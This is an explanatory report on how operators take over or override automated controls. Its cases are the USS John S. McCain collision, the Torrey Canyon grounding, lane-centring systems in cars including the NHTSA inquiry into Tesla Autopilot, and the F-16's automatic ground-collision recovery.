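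At first the ship turned slowly, because nobody was holding the right rudder it needed to stay on course. Uneven thrust then made it turn faster. The two propeller controls were normally *ganged*, or linked, so that moving one moved both. During a transfer the system separated them, and the sailor taking over had to link them again by ticking a small box on the screen. The lee helmsman remembered ticking it, but the logs show that the controls stayed separate, so when he reduced speed, he slowed only the left propeller.

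About two minutes before the collision, the left shaft was turning at 66 revolutions per minute and the right at 90, with the blades at the same angle. A propeller's thrust grows roughly with the square of its rotation speed, so the left propeller was producing about (66/90)², or 54 per cent, of the right's thrust. The real imbalance was probably larger, because a propeller on a fast-moving ship loses thrust even more steeply when its rotation slows. The ship's rate of turn rose from about 0.2 degrees per second at 05:22 to 0.5 at 05:23.

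The captain later recalled staring at an indicator that showed the rudders at zero while the ship swung left. He and his second-in-command concentrated on the steering, which had given so many false alarms, and missed the problem with the propellers. Their orders to slow down were sensible responses to a steering failure, but they made the turn worse because the propellers were being controlled separately.

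### A red button that worked the wrong way round

The crew could have ended the steering problem within seconds. The NTSB found that if they had pressed the override button on the bridge when the steering seemed to fail, they would have regained control and probably avoided the collision. The Diplomat (2017) notes that they could also have taken control back at the wheel.

Many of the crew, however, believed that the red button sent steering to the stern. When an officer ordered aft steering to take over, a sailor there pressed the button and gained control. A sailor on the bridge, trying to help, then pressed the button there and took control back. The label "override to manual" did little to prevent this because it names a mode rather than a place. Wording such as "steer from here" would have made it clear to the bridge sailor what his button did.

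Aft steering's second takeover introduced another error. According to the Transport Safety Investigation Bureau, sailors there had turned the rudders 33 degrees left to test that they had control, then changed back to computer-assisted mode without first centring them. The ship turned left even faster. Right rudder had nearly stopped the swing when the tanker hit. The Washington Examiner's *'30 seconds'* reports the NTSB's conclusion that the crew could still have avoided the collision 30 seconds before it happened, almost exactly when aft steering regained control for the last time.

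The tanker's bow opened a 28-foot hole into two sleeping compartments. One of them flooded in under a minute, and only two of the 12 sailors in it escaped.

### What the helmsman could see

The screens on both consoles showed which station had the steering, in a small box with green text slightly larger than 12-point type. ProPublica had a modeller rebuild the consoles from the Navy's technical manual, photographs and videos. *How We Reconstructed the Flawed Navigation Controls* concludes from the model that a sailor could easily miss both this box and the setting that linked the propellers. ProPublica built the model to show how confusing the controls were and did not test people on it, so it doesn't measure how often a trained crew would miss the display.

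The helmsman's wheel still turned when another station had control, so losing control to that station felt the same as a broken steering gear. A sailor who doubts the steering will naturally look at the rudders and the wheel, and neither showed which station had control.

A light and a sound at the station losing control, like those that signal an airliner's autopilot disengaging, would have alerted the helmsman when control transferred. The designers could also have programmed the computer to detect when someone turns a wheel that has no control, and to display a large message naming the station that is steering. A person who turns such a wheel probably believes he is steering. This method doesn't require the computer to detect a fault, which matters because the McCain's steering had none.

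### The findings on design

The NTSB found that the touchscreen system's design made the errors that led to the collision more likely. When two physical throttles sit side by side at different angles, an operator can easily notice the mismatch, even in the dark. According to Task & Purpose, the NTSB's report says that physical throttles make it easier to tell whether the propellers are turning at the same speed, and that operators often prefer them because they can feel their position.

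The NTSB recommended that the Navy follow an established standard for designing ship controls around their users. It also recommended permanent guidance telling destroyer crews to use the computer-assisted modes except in an emergency. This guidance would restore the two-person safeguard immediately, without new equipment. But the captain had switched out of computer-assisted steering because of repeated false alarms, and other captains shared his doubts about it. Unless the Navy also made the computer more reliable, crews would still have the same reason to bypass it.

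### The findings on training

The Navy's 2017 inquiry mostly faulted the crew. According to USNI News' *USS Fitzgerald, USS John S. McCain Collision Report* (2017), it found that nobody on the bridge, including the captain, was properly trained to operate the console during a steering failure. Several of the sailors on watch were on temporary assignment from a cruiser with a quite different steering system. The chief petty officer responsible for training had received at most an hour of instruction on the McCain's system.

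The NTSB agreed that the training was inadequate, but it named the Navy's lack of effective oversight as the probable cause, because that had led to both the poor training and inadequate procedures. The written instructions on the bridge did not explain how to move control between stations. ProPublica found that the Navy's manual did not fully describe how to split steering and thrust in backup manual mode, and did not mention the box for linking the propellers. More training from that manual would have done little to prepare the crew for what happened.

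The Navy nevertheless prosecuted the captain and the chief petty officer, and both pleaded guilty to dereliction of duty. A Navy spokesman said in 2019 that the navigation system had not played a major role. This is hard to reconcile with the Navy's instructions to other destroyers after the accident, which warned that the system's flexibility could lead to "inadvertent transfer of control or loss of awareness of control location". The captain did make serious errors, such as ignoring advice to bring in a larger, more specialised bridge team before entering the strait. But because of the system's design, a small slip caused a problem that several experienced officers could not diagnose in three minutes.

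The same instructions required captains to split steering and thrust between two sailors whenever they used the system, which is the split the McCain's captain had ordered. The NTSB criticised the timing of his order, because rearranging critical controls close to other ships increased the risk. Crews can follow the instructions and avoid this added risk by splitting the controls before they reach crowded water.

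### The findings on fatigue

The NTSB also found that the bridge crew, particularly the lee helmsman, were acutely fatigued, which affected their awareness and response. Navy Times' *New report blames Big Navy for fatal collision* (2019) describes a crew that was overworked and exhausted long before that night. The captain had delayed the larger bridge team until 06:00 partly so that his sailors could sleep another hour. He accepted the risk of a smaller team to reduce the risk from fatigue, and had too few rested people to reduce both.

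Fatigue makes a small indicator easier to overlook, but it does not explain why so many of the crew misunderstood the red button. The NTSB recommended that the Navy adopt the rest standards for merchant crews. According to the Singapore report, the Navy planned to increase crew numbers and replace its five-hours-on, ten-hours-off watches with schedules that follow the body's daily rhythm.

### Back to physical throttles

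In August 2019, the Navy announced that it would return its destroyers to physical throttles and a traditional helm. According to USNI News' *Navy Reverting DDGs Back to Physical Throttles, After Fleet Rejects Touchscreen Controls* (2019), Rear Admiral Bill Galinis, who ran the Navy's shipbuilding programmes, told an engineering meeting that throttles had been "probably the number-one feedback from the fleet". He said shipbuilders had a lot of say in the design of the bridge because no Navy specification covered it. The new throttles would come as a kit that was relatively easy to install.

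TechSpot's *The US Navy is replacing touchscreen controls with mechanical versions* says the first ships to get the new controls would be the USS Ramage, due for conversion in the summer of 2020, and the USS Ted Stevens, which was not yet in service. In December 2019, Miller and colleagues reported a plan to retrofit 32 existing destroyers over seven years and to fit the new controls to newly built ones. On that schedule, the work would finish around the end of 2026. We can't tell from the 2019 plans how many ships have the new throttles now.

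Physical throttles most directly address the unmatched propellers. By themselves, they would not have stopped the steering from moving to the lee helm or shown the helmsman where it had gone. The simplified touchscreens in the same plan could help if they prominently show which station has control.

### Torrey Canyon, 1967

Mechanical controls can also make it unclear who or what is steering. On 18 March 1967, the Liberian-registered tanker Torrey Canyon was approaching the Seven Stones reef, between Cornwall and the Isles of Scilly, when the master needed to turn sharply. The helmsman turned the wheel, but the ship did not respond because a selector lever was in a position that disconnected the wheel. Accounts differ on whether the lever was still set to autopilot or in a third position used for another means of steering. By the time the master found the problem and moved the lever, it was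 too late to miss the reef. Most of the tanker's cargo of crude oil spilled into the sea.

The Liberian inquiry blamed the master, who had taken a shorter route close to the reef to save time. The route left him very little room for delay. But the selector had the same weakness as the McCain's wheel, because the helmsman could discover that he was not steering only by trying to turn. A physical lever is easy to see and feel, but a helmsman in a hurry looks ahead instead of checking the lever.

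### Controls that move to show who is in command

Ordinary physical controls have another limitation when several stations share control. Suppose a helmsman leaves two throttle levers set for 20 knots, and the lee helm takes over and slows the ship to 5. If the helmsman takes control back, his levers still point to 20, so either the ship speeds up unexpectedly or the levers have no effect until he moves them to match the current setting.

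A motor in the lever could keep its position matched to the actual command. *Bring Buttons Back* (Goedicke, Sirkin and colleagues, 2026) proposes controls of this kind, called Physically Stateful Interfaces. Both the person and the automation can move the control, so its position always shows the state of the system. Audio mixing desks already use a version of this, with motors that move the sliders. The paper uses the McCain as one of its examples and sets out four design considerations, which apply to the ship as follows.

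| Consideration | What the designer has to settle | Example on a ship like the McCain |
|---|---|---|
| Affordance | Which actions the control makes available and obvious | Two levers that a sailor can visibly join together |
| State legibility | How the control's position shows the system's state | A "steering here" button that pops out when another station takes over |
| Bounded control | What the user can, cannot or should do, including overriding | An override button whose effect is clear before anyone presses it |
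| Shared control | How person and automation can use one control without contradiction | A throttle lever that moves when another station changes speed |

The paper describes three groups of behaviour. A control can change or reset itself, as when a light switch flips because a timer has turned on the lamp. It can resist or hide, as when the button for a convertible's roof retracts once the car is moving. Or it can make itself prominent, as when the cover over an emergency stop button opens because a chemical process is becoming unstable.

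Most of these uses are imagined. The researchers have built early prototypes, including a push-button that can release itself from its pressed position and resist a finger. They say they need a more robust design that others can reproduce before they can establish whether such controls work as intended. The paper reports no trial with operators, so it offers no evidence that people would notice a moving control sooner than a message on a screen.

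Its diagnosis of the McCain collision is also incomplete. The paper uses the psychologist Don Norman's distinction between difficulty in acting on a system and difficulty in reading its state, and attributes the collision mainly to difficulty in acting, because the touchscreen buried essential controls. The crew did have trouble with the menus, but the helmsman had a wheel and a red button in front of him and did not use either to take back the steering, because he did not know he had lost it to the lee helm. That was a difficulty in reading the system's state, so a control that visibly changes when it loses command is more relevant to the accident than the paper suggests.

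Resistance is the behaviour that needs most caution. A button that stiffens when the computer assesses an action as unsafe is useful in the paper's example of connecting a generator to the grid at the right moment. On an override button it would be dangerous, because the operator may be trying to override that very assessment. The paper allows for resistance that a user can overcome with extra force, but a tired sailor in the dark could take a stiff button for a broken one. A motorised control can also stick or move wrongly, giving a false indication that is more convincing than a line of green text. It would be safer for the automation to move an override control only to show which station is in command, and never to make it harder to press.

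## Lane-centring cars: steering with, against or without the assistance

A lane-centring system uses a camera to find the lane markings and a motor to steer the car between them. It usually works alongside adaptive cruise control, which handles the speed. The driver remains responsible and has to correct the steering when the system makes a mistake. In most of these cars a shaft still connects the steering wheel to the front wheels, so the driver and the motor turn the same column, and the driver can steer against the motor at any time. Some systems keep assisting when this happens, while others stop until the driver switches them on again, and many owners don't know which kind they have.

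### How two torques add on one column

*Torque* is turning force, measured in newton metres (N m). A pull of 10 newtons, about the weight of a litre of water, at the rim of a steering wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres produces 1.9 N m. The driver's torque and the motor's add up:

net torque = driver's torque + motor's torque − resistance from the tyres

The column turns until the three balance. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system for teaching advanced driving in which the sum of the two torques also sets the steering. At the highest level of assistance, however, the motor adds a torque meant to cancel the driver's, which gives the automatic function full authority. Sharing a column therefore doesn't guarantee that the driver can overpower the motor. To guarantee that, the designer must limit the motor's torque or make the motor yield.

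To make the motor yield, the car has to measure the driver's torque separately from the motor's. In a typical electric power-steering system, a thin steel rod called a torsion bar joins the part of the column that the driver turns to the part that the motor turns. When the driver pulls on the wheel, the bar twists slightly and a sensor measures the twist. If the bar's stiffness is 2 N m per degree, for example, a twist of 1.5 degrees corresponds to a pull of 3 N m. If the motor turns the column while nobody is holding the wheel, the wheel follows and the bar hardly twists.

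The computer compares the measured torque with a threshold and treats any higher torque as an override. It cannot detect why the driver is applying the torque. A hand hanging on one side of the wheel with a weight of 10 newtons produces the same 1.9 N m as a deliberate pull of equal force.

The motor that centres the car in its lane usually also provides the power steering. Cutting its power would stop the lane centring but leave the driver with heavy, unassisted steering. This common cutout would be milder than the one on the 737 MAX, because the driver could still turn the front wheels through the steering shaft. Carmakers instead use a selective cutout, in which software stops the lane-centring command but leaves the power steering on.

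### A worked example of the threshold

Suppose a driver on a straight road wants to keep to the left side of the lane while passing a lorry. The motor steers the car back towards the centre with 4 N m of torque per metre of offset, up to 3 N m, and the override threshold is 2 N m.

| Distance from the centre | Torque the driver must hold | Force at the rim | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 m | 1 N m | 5 N | The assistance keeps pulling back |
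| 0.4 m | 1.6 N m | 8 N | The assistance keeps pulling back |
| 0.5 m | 2 N m | 11 N | The driver reaches the threshold |
| 0.75 m, with no threshold | 3 N m | 16 N | The motor pulls as hard as it can |

A driver who wants to stay 0.4 metres from the centre has to keep holding the wheel against the motor while passing the lorry, but moving out to 0.5 metres overrides the assistance. If the motor's 2 N m then suddenly drops to zero, nothing opposes the driver's own 2 N m, and the car swerves further left than the driver intended.

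*Design intent gets lost in translation* (Mueller, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024) describes a remedy that some carmakers use. The motor resists strongly when the driver first turns the wheel, then quickly gives way as the driver keeps turning. If the motor in the example faded out over a second, the driver would have time to ease off too.

Researchers have also proposed making the whole handover gradual. *An Adaptive Transition Framework for Game-Theoretic Based Takeover* (2025) weights the driver's goals in proportion to α and the assistance's goals in proportion to 1 − α. As α rises from 0 to 1, authority moves to the driver, who can feel through the wheel what the assistance is doing. A gradual handover avoids the jerk, but partway through, neither the driver nor the assistance fully controls the steering. That makes it a poor choice for a driver who has just seen a motorcycle that the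 car has not detected.

Changing the threshold creates other problems. At 1 N m, a hand resting on the wheel would often switch off the assistance. At 4 N m, a resting hand would not switch it off, but neither would a steady pull, because the motor in the example never resists with more than 3 N m. The driver would have to jerk the wheel to reach the threshold.

### What the UN regulations require

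Many countries outside the United States apply United Nations vehicle regulations. UN Regulation 79, on steering equipment, sets 50 newtons as the maximum force a driver may need to override lane-keeping assistance. On a wheel with a radius of 0.19 metres, that is a torque of 9.5 N m, more than three times the strongest pull in the example. A driver could therefore feel strong resistance from a car that meets the limit. UN Regulation 171, which covers newer assistance systems that the driver must supervise, also requires the driver's steering to override the system's.

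UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, which lets drivers stop watching the road until the car asks them to take over. An accidental override is more dangerous here because the driver may not be ready to steer. To prevent this, the regulation requires an override to exceed a threshold of both force and duration. It also requires the off control to be protected against accidental use, such as by a double press.

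### What the car does after an override

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by American insurers, tested how four systems responded to gentle steering from one side of the lane to the other, and reported the results in *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024). Carmakers can change these responses with a software update, so newer cars may differ.

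| System | While the driver steers | After the driver stops steering |
|---|---|---|
| Ford BlueCruise and Nissan ProPILOT Assist | Lane centring stays on and lets the driver choose the position | It continues |
| General Motors (GM) Super Cruise | Lane centring stops | It can resume once the driver has re-centred the car, sometimes after a lag |
| Tesla Autopilot | Lane centring stops | It stays off until the driver reactivates it |

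In the terms used for aircraft, drivers can override the Ford and Nissan systems by steering, while steering against Autopilot disengages the lane centring. Super Cruise is in between, because the override lasts until the car is back in the centre of its lane.

The pedals work differently from the steering wheel. According to Mueller and colleagues, pressing the accelerator overrides any of the four systems until the driver releases the pedal. Pressing the brake switches off all support until the driver reactivates it. The brake is a good off control in that every driver can find it without looking, but it also slows the car, which may be the wrong response on ice or with a lorry close behind.

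Steering can also switch off the lane centring while the speed control continues, which is a *partial disengagement*. Super Cruise works this way. Autopilot has also worked this way on many cars, where steering against it may switch off its Autosteer function but not its Traffic-Aware Cruise Control. This is convenient when a driver wants to avoid a pothole without slowing down, but dangerous when the driver has nudged the wheel without noticing, because the car keeps its speed and feels much as it did before.

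Suppose such a car is travelling at 110 km/h (30.6 metres per second) and its heading is one degree off the direction of the lane. It drifts sideways at 30.6 × sin 1°, or about 0.53 metres per second. If the side of the car is 0.9 metres from the lane marking, it crosses the marking in 1.7 seconds. If the override had also stopped the speed control, the car would have begun to slow down, giving the driver another sign that something had changed. A clear sound when the steering assistance ends would be better still, because the driver would not have to notice a small change in speed.

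### Haptic shared control

In *haptic shared control* (haptic means relating to touch), the motor constantly applies a moderate torque while the driver keeps both hands on the wheel. The driver feels which way the automatic function is pushing the wheel, and can follow it by relaxing or overpower it by gripping harder and stiffening the arms. Bhardwaj, Ghasemi and colleagues (2020), in *Who's the Boss?*, compare this to two people moving a piece of furniture together.

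A simple model explains why stiff arms work. Treat the driver's arms and the motor as two springs, each pulling the wheel towards its own preferred angle. If the arms have stiffness K₁ and pull towards angle θ₁, and the motor has stiffness K₂ and pulls towards θ₂, the wheel settles at

θ = (K₁θ₁ + K₂θ₂) / (K₁ + K₂)

Suppose the driver wants to turn the wheel 10 degrees while the automatic function acts to hold it straight, with a motor stiffness of 0.1 N m per degree. If the driver's arms are relaxed, with a stiffness of 0.05 N m per degree, the wheel turns only 3.3 degrees. If the driver stiffens them to 0.4 N m per degree, it turns 8 degrees, and aiming a little further gives the remaining 2. The driver can therefore take as much control as the situation needs without crossing a threshold or using a switch.

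The model also explains why the motor keeps pulling for as long as the driver's and the automation's steering angles differ, which is the main drawback. Bhardwaj and colleagues reduced this problem by feeding the current steering angle back into the path planner, which worked out a new path from that angle about three times a second. Without this feedback, their motor controller could have pushed harder the longer the difference lasted, because it added up past errors until the two angles matched again.

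Drivers may accept some resistance. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises a lane-change experiment in which haptic shared control increased the torque at the start of the manoeuvre. The drivers kept their lane better than with manual steering and still felt comfortable and in control.

### An experiment on who should take over

Bhardwaj and colleagues asked 11 people to drive a simulated military vehicle around an 850-metre track at a constant 10 metres per second. Each run had ten obstacles, which came into view at 40 metres and so left four seconds to react. The researchers hid two obstacles from the driver and another two from the automatic function. Each driver tried three ways of combining the two:

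- In "Autopilot", the automatic function steered, and the driver pressed a red button on the wheel to take over or hand back control.
- In "Active Safety", the driver steered, and the automatic function took over forcefully when it predicted a collision.
- In haptic shared control, both acted on the wheel all the time.

| Obstacles hit | Visible to both | Hidden from the driver | Hidden from the automatic function | Total |
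|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autopilot | 5 of 198 | 4 of 66 | 1 of 66 | 10 of 330 |
| Active Safety | 3 of 198 | 19 of 66 | 0 of 66 | 22 of 330 |
| Haptic shared control | 1 of 198 | 3 of 66 | 2 of 66 | 6 of 330 |

Drivers alone hit every obstacle they couldn't see, or 20 per cent of the total, so every combination was an improvement. Almost all of the many hits under Active Safety involved obstacles hidden from the driver. The automatic function had to take the wheel from drivers who saw no reason to turn, and some of them probably resisted.

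The researchers conclude that haptic shared control gave the best overall performance, but the evidence for its advantage over the button is weaker. Six hits against ten is a small difference, and the only statistically significant differences in hits between the schemes involved Active Safety. Drivers sharing control started to avoid obstacles slightly earlier than those using the button, at 11.3 metres on average against 10.4, and took a slightly tighter path around them, but both differences were only just significant.

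The test also favoured the button. The drivers knew that the automatic function would miss two obstacles in every run of about 90 seconds, so they had much more reason to keep watching than a driver whose car has centred itself faultlessly for months.

### When the assistance fails without warning

de Winter and colleagues describe a 2008 simulator study by Flemisch and others in which the assistance failed silently just before a curve. Drivers who had been sharing control through the wheel stayed in their lane. All those who had left the steering to the automatic function went off the road. This is the worst moment for such a failure, since on a straight road the drivers would have had more time to notice. De Winter himself objects that a complete sensor failure just before a curve, with a driver unaware of the system's limits, must be rare.

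The system may more often fail by overlooking another road user while it keeps steering. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026) tested this with 24 drivers aged 23 to 36 at Delft University of Technology in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*. *Meaningful human control*, a standard from the ethics of automation, requires that a system respond to the reasons of the people concerned and that at least one person be responsible for what it does.

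The drivers wore virtual-reality headsets and steered along a country road at a fixed 50 km/h, overtaking slower traffic as other vehicles came towards them. Each drove once by hand, four times with haptic shared control and four times with traded control. In every assisted run, the automatic function steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, and the driver had to prevent the collision.

In traded control, the automatic function stopped steering completely when the driver's torque exceeded 0.2 N m. That is about 1 newton at the rim of an ordinary wheel, roughly the weight of a small apple. The function gradually resumed steering once the torque had stayed below the threshold for more than a second. This version had no warning sounds or takeover requests, so the study compares two simple designs, not the best available examples of each.

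After each run, the drivers rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including that they had enough control, felt responsible and felt that the car understood their intentions. The researchers compared these ratings with measurements of the driving. The table gives differences in standard deviations, so a difference of 1 is large compared with the usual variation between runs.

| Measure | Result with shared control compared with traded control |
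|---|---|
| Reaction time | Shorter by 1.33 |
| Driver's highest steering torque | Lower by 0.57 |
| Shortest time to collision with the motorcyclist | Longer by 0.35 |
| Number of takeovers | Higher by 1.37 |
| Opposing torques, steering reversals, jerkiness and distance from the planned path | No clear difference |

The differences in reaction time and takeovers are hard to interpret because the researchers had to detect reactions and takeovers differently in the two modes. In shared control, they counted a reaction from the moment the two torques opposed each other. A driver who was only holding the wheel steady would have opposed the motor as soon as it began to turn, and so would have seemed to react at once. The time to collision is better evidence because the researchers calculated it the same way for both modes. It also favoured shared control, though by much less.

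### How much effort an override should take

In their written answers, drivers in the Delft study linked feeling in control to how easily they could override the steering. When they felt forces against their intention, they felt that the car was taking control away. One driver said that the car seemed to understand them when its resistance was low. The measurements showed a similar pattern. The more the driver's and the car's torques opposed each other, the lower drivers rated the car's understanding of their intentions.

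This was the only one of 15 predicted links between ratings and behaviour that the data confirmed. It is unlikely to be a chance result of running many tests, since a single test would produce such a result only about 1 time in 1,000 if there were no real link. But the automatic function was following a recorded path, without any understanding of the driver, so a light steering feel can give drivers an unwarranted impression of cooperation.

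Drivers described the forces in traded control as more invasive, even though the threshold was low enough that a touch stopped the motor. Four of them mentioned the effort of readjusting after abrupt takeovers. The motor had already stopped pushing by then, so the drivers' higher peak torques probably came from reacting later and having to correct more sharply. When the assistance returns may matter as much as the threshold. In this design, a driver who relaxed for a little over a second while overtaking would feel the motor start to pull again.

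Drivers' sense of control is also a poor measure of their actual control. They were more likely to rate their control as sufficient in runs where they had reacted more slowly, the opposite of what the researchers expected. George and colleagues recommend making interventions effortless, showing clearly what the automatic function intends, and settling who has authority. They treat the results as preliminary because the drivers were few, young and mostly from the university. Drivers may also have intervened later than they would have on a road, because the simulator carried no risk of injury.

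### Should drivers share control or hand it over?

Abbink and de Winter used to debate this question in front of their students. Their 2022 paper on shared and traded control, written with a third author, sets out their cases.

Abbink argues for haptic shared control whenever the driver is responsible for the car's mistakes. Drivers with their hands on the wheel can feel what the automatic function is doing, learn where it fails and correct it with quick reflexes. A system that switches off when the driver steers needs a threshold, and any threshold will sometimes be wrong. Abbink would accept traded control once a carmaker is confident enough to take responsibility for the driving.

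De Winter replies that sharing brings small benefits and new problems. In one simulator study, drivers with shared control stayed closer to the centre of a narrow lane, at an average distance of 7.4 centimetres instead of 8.7, but they also drove faster, at 113 km/h instead of 106. The motor's torque is sometimes too weak to feel, so the driver can't rely on touch to know whether the assistance is on. If the car starts a lane change that the driver doesn't want, the driver and the motor will turn the wheel in opposite directions.

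He also uses results from an experiment on emergency steering, in which the automatic function either avoided a pedestrian or wrongly steered into oncoming traffic. Assuming that it acts correctly in 99 per cent of emergencies, he calculates the following collisions per 1,000 emergencies:

| Who steers in the emergency | Collisions per 1,000 |
|---|---|
| The automatic function alone | 10 |
| Shared control with strong guidance | 55 |
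| Shared control with weak guidance | 228 |

This is a good argument for letting a car act alone in the last second before a crash, when a driver has little time to do better. It applies less to ordinary lane centring, where the driver often has better information than the car and several seconds to use it. In the same experiment, guidance strong enough to prevent drivers' errors could also be too strong for them to overpower when the automatic function was wrong. Shared control did better when time was short in an older experiment, also summarised in *Buzz Buzz*. With 1.4 seconds left before contact, drivers hit 15.2 per cent of obstacles with shared control and 21.2 per cent when steering manually.

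Petermeijer, the paper's third author, concludes that the choice between traded and shared control depends on how much warning the driver gets. A complete handover works if the car can alert the driver well in advance, but the driver should already be steering if it may fail suddenly. On a test track, he and others had the assistance steer a car uncomfortably close to a parked one. Drivers using traded control switched the assistance off by taking over, while those using shared control had to steer against it. The drivers preferred shared control, but both designs caused some annoyance.

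### What car owners believe and intend

A survey of owners can test claims made by both sides. Mueller and colleagues questioned 1,260 American owners of Tesla, GM, Ford and Nissan or Infiniti cars between August 2023 and March 2024. They showed each owner a video of a driver steering gently from one side of the lane to the other, asked how their own system responds to this, and then played three motorway scenes.

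Most owners in all four groups of the survey believed that their system stays on while they steer, and only a small minority in each thought it switches off completely. Most Tesla and GM owners were therefore wrong, although they had owned their cars for an average of 21 and 14 months respectively. These results give little support to the argument that switching off prevents mode confusion because the driver always knows who is steering.

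The argument for the assistance staying on is that it keeps drivers involved, which the survey moderately supports. In the most alarming scene, a pickup was towing a trailer that swayed in and out of the next lane.

| When passing the swaying trailer | Tesla | GM | Ford | Nissan/Infiniti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Would steer to one side of the lane | 33% | 33% | 44% | 41% |
| Would keep both hands off the wheel | 9% | 11% | 7% | 3% |

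After adjusting for owners' usual habits, the researchers found that those whose systems stay on were 29 per cent more likely to say they would steer to one side (95 per cent confidence interval 12 to 46). They were also 48 per cent less likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, but the absolute difference was small because only about one in ten owners in the other groups said they would. On an empty road, the groups hardly differed in where they said they would put their hands.

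The lead author, Alexandra Mueller, suggests that drivers avoid steering when it means repeatedly reactivating the system. This is plausible but untested, since people choose their cars, and Ford and Nissan owners may differ from other owners in other ways. The survey also relies on what people say they would do rather than on observed behaviour. The researchers could not measure how hard each system resists steering, although they note that some systems that stay on push back so hard that drivers complain of "fighting" them.

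Evidence from actual driving is less favourable to shared control. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* reports that drivers of a Volvo S90 became disengaged while using Pilot Assist, which combines lane centring with adaptive cruise control. They were less likely to become disengaged with adaptive cruise control alone than when driving manually. De Winter counts Pilot Assist as haptic shared control, so drivers can evidently lose focus even when their hands stay involved. Petermeijer makes the same point in the debate.

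IIHS nevertheless supports shared steering. In *Automated systems need stronger safeguards to keep drivers focused on the road*, IIHS researchers recommended that cars respond to the driver's steering even with lane centring on. For its highest safeguard rating, IIHS now requires lane centring that does not discourage the driver from steering. It also requires cameras or other monitors that check both gaze and hand position, which is sensible given the Volvo results.

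### Tesla's Autopilot under investigation

The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), investigated Autopilot from 2021 to 2024. NHTSA drove Teslas and rival cars to compare, among other things, how much authority each system had and how it kept drivers engaged. Its engineers found that Autopilot, unlike the rival systems they tested, resisted manual steering and switched Autosteer off if the driver persisted. They thought this could discourage drivers from taking part in the steering, which is also how Mueller explains the survey results.

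NHTSA also analysed 956 crashes reported up to 30 August 2023. According to the breakdown quoted by Teslarati, it set aside 489 because Autopilot was not in use, another vehicle was at fault, there was insufficient information or the crash was otherwise unrelated. It sorted the other 467 into three groups.

| Type of crash | Number | Share of the 467 |
|---|---|---|
| The front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to avoid | 211 | 45% |
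| The Tesla left the road in slippery conditions | 145 | 31% |
| The Tesla left the road after the driver inadvertently switched off Autosteer | 111 | 24% |

The Washington Times (2024) also reports the 111 crashes in the last group. In these cases, the override ended the assistance without the driver knowing. Tesla's design therefore had two opposite faults. Overriding it took enough effort to discourage some drivers from steering deliberately, yet other drivers could end the assistance accidentally. Lowering the threshold would reduce the first problem and worsen the second. A system that stays on when the driver steers avoids much of this conflict, because an accidental nudge moves the car slightly and the assistance then brings it back.

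The figures can't show how often accidental overrides lead to crashes. Nobody has published how many times drivers switched off Autosteer by accident and noticed in time, or how many comparable crashes happened in Fords and Nissans. Drivers who have just left the road also have a reason to say that the car was steering, because they may want to avoid blame.

Drivers also can't count on the car to hand over control in time. In an earlier analysis of 16 crashes into emergency and road-maintenance vehicles, NHTSA found that, on average, Autopilot gave up control less than a second before impact. At 100 km/h, a car travels 28 metres in a second, and few drivers could understand the situation and steer away in that distance. To avoid these crashes, drivers needed to take over long before the car prompted them.

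Tesla recalled all its cars with Autopilot in December 2023. According to NHTSA, the company acknowledged that the system's controls might not be enough to prevent misuse, and promised changes that included reducing mode confusion. NHTSA closed its investigation in April 2024, concluding that Autopilot's warnings and controls had in some circumstances been insufficient for a system that needs constant supervision. The same day, it opened a new investigation into whether the recall had fixed the problem.

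## Fighter aircraft: overriding automatic recovery and machine-learning pilots

Many US Air Force F-16 fighters have a function that takes control from the pilot when the aeroplane is about to hit the ground, pulls up and then returns control. On a modified F-16 called the X-62A, machine-learning agents fly continuously while a safety pilot watches. In both cases the pilot can stop the automatic commands and still fly with the stick. Wrongly overriding a recovery is more dangerous than disengaging an agent unnecessarily, because the aeroplane may hit the ground within seconds. An unnecessary disengagement usually only wastes a test run.

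### Why warnings were not enough

*Controlled flight into terrain* means flying a working aeroplane into the ground. The pilot may be disoriented, absorbed in another task or unconscious from hard manoeuvring. Griffin, Turner and colleagues (2012), in *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations*, call it the leading cause of death in US Air Force fighters. It accounted for a quarter of the fighters destroyed over forty years.

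The Air Force tried warnings first. They had to sound early enough for the pilot to react, so they often sounded when the pilot had already seen the ground. Pilots learned to ignore the warnings and, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine, some switched them off. Griffin and colleagues add that extra training didn't prevent these accidents and that a pilot's flying experience didn't predict them. An unconscious pilot can't respond to a warning, so the Air Force needed a function that could fly the recovery automatically.

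### How the recovery works

The automatic ground collision avoidance system, or Auto GCAS, uses satellite navigation to locate the aeroplane on a digital map of ground heights. The computer scans a fan-shaped area ahead, which curves when the aeroplane is turning. It divides the area into strips across the flight path and keeps the highest point in each to produce a side view of the ground.

The computer also keeps predicting the path a recovery would follow from the aeroplane's present position. In a recovery, the aeroplane rolls to wings level and then pulls up at 5 g, which presses the pilot into the seat with five times their normal weight. If the predicted path touches the side view of the ground, the recovery begins. The pilot gets control back once the aeroplane is clear.

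A simplified calculation gives the height that a recovery needs. Suppose the aeroplane dives at angle γ and constant speed V, takes t seconds to roll level and then pulls up at n g:

height needed = V·t·sin γ + (V²/g)·ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

The first term is the height lost during the roll and the second is the height lost during the pull-up. At 200 metres per second (about 390 knots), with one second for the roll and a 5 g pull-up, the results are:

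| Dive angle | Height needed | How early a recovery at a fixed 650 m would start |
|---|---|---|
| 10° | 50 m | 17 seconds |
| 30° | 230 m | 4 seconds |
| 60° | 650 m | Just in time |

A fixed trigger height that protects a pilot in a steep dive would interrupt a shallow dive long before there was any danger. *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (Lyons, Ho and colleagues, 2015) reports that earlier developers had used height to judge whether an intervention was a nuisance, while the Auto GCAS team used time.

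### Why collision avoidance comes last

The designers required the system to do no harm, to avoid interfering with the pilot's mission and to prevent collisions, in that order of priority. The system therefore becomes inactive if a recovery might damage the aeroplane or stop the pilot from doing the job.

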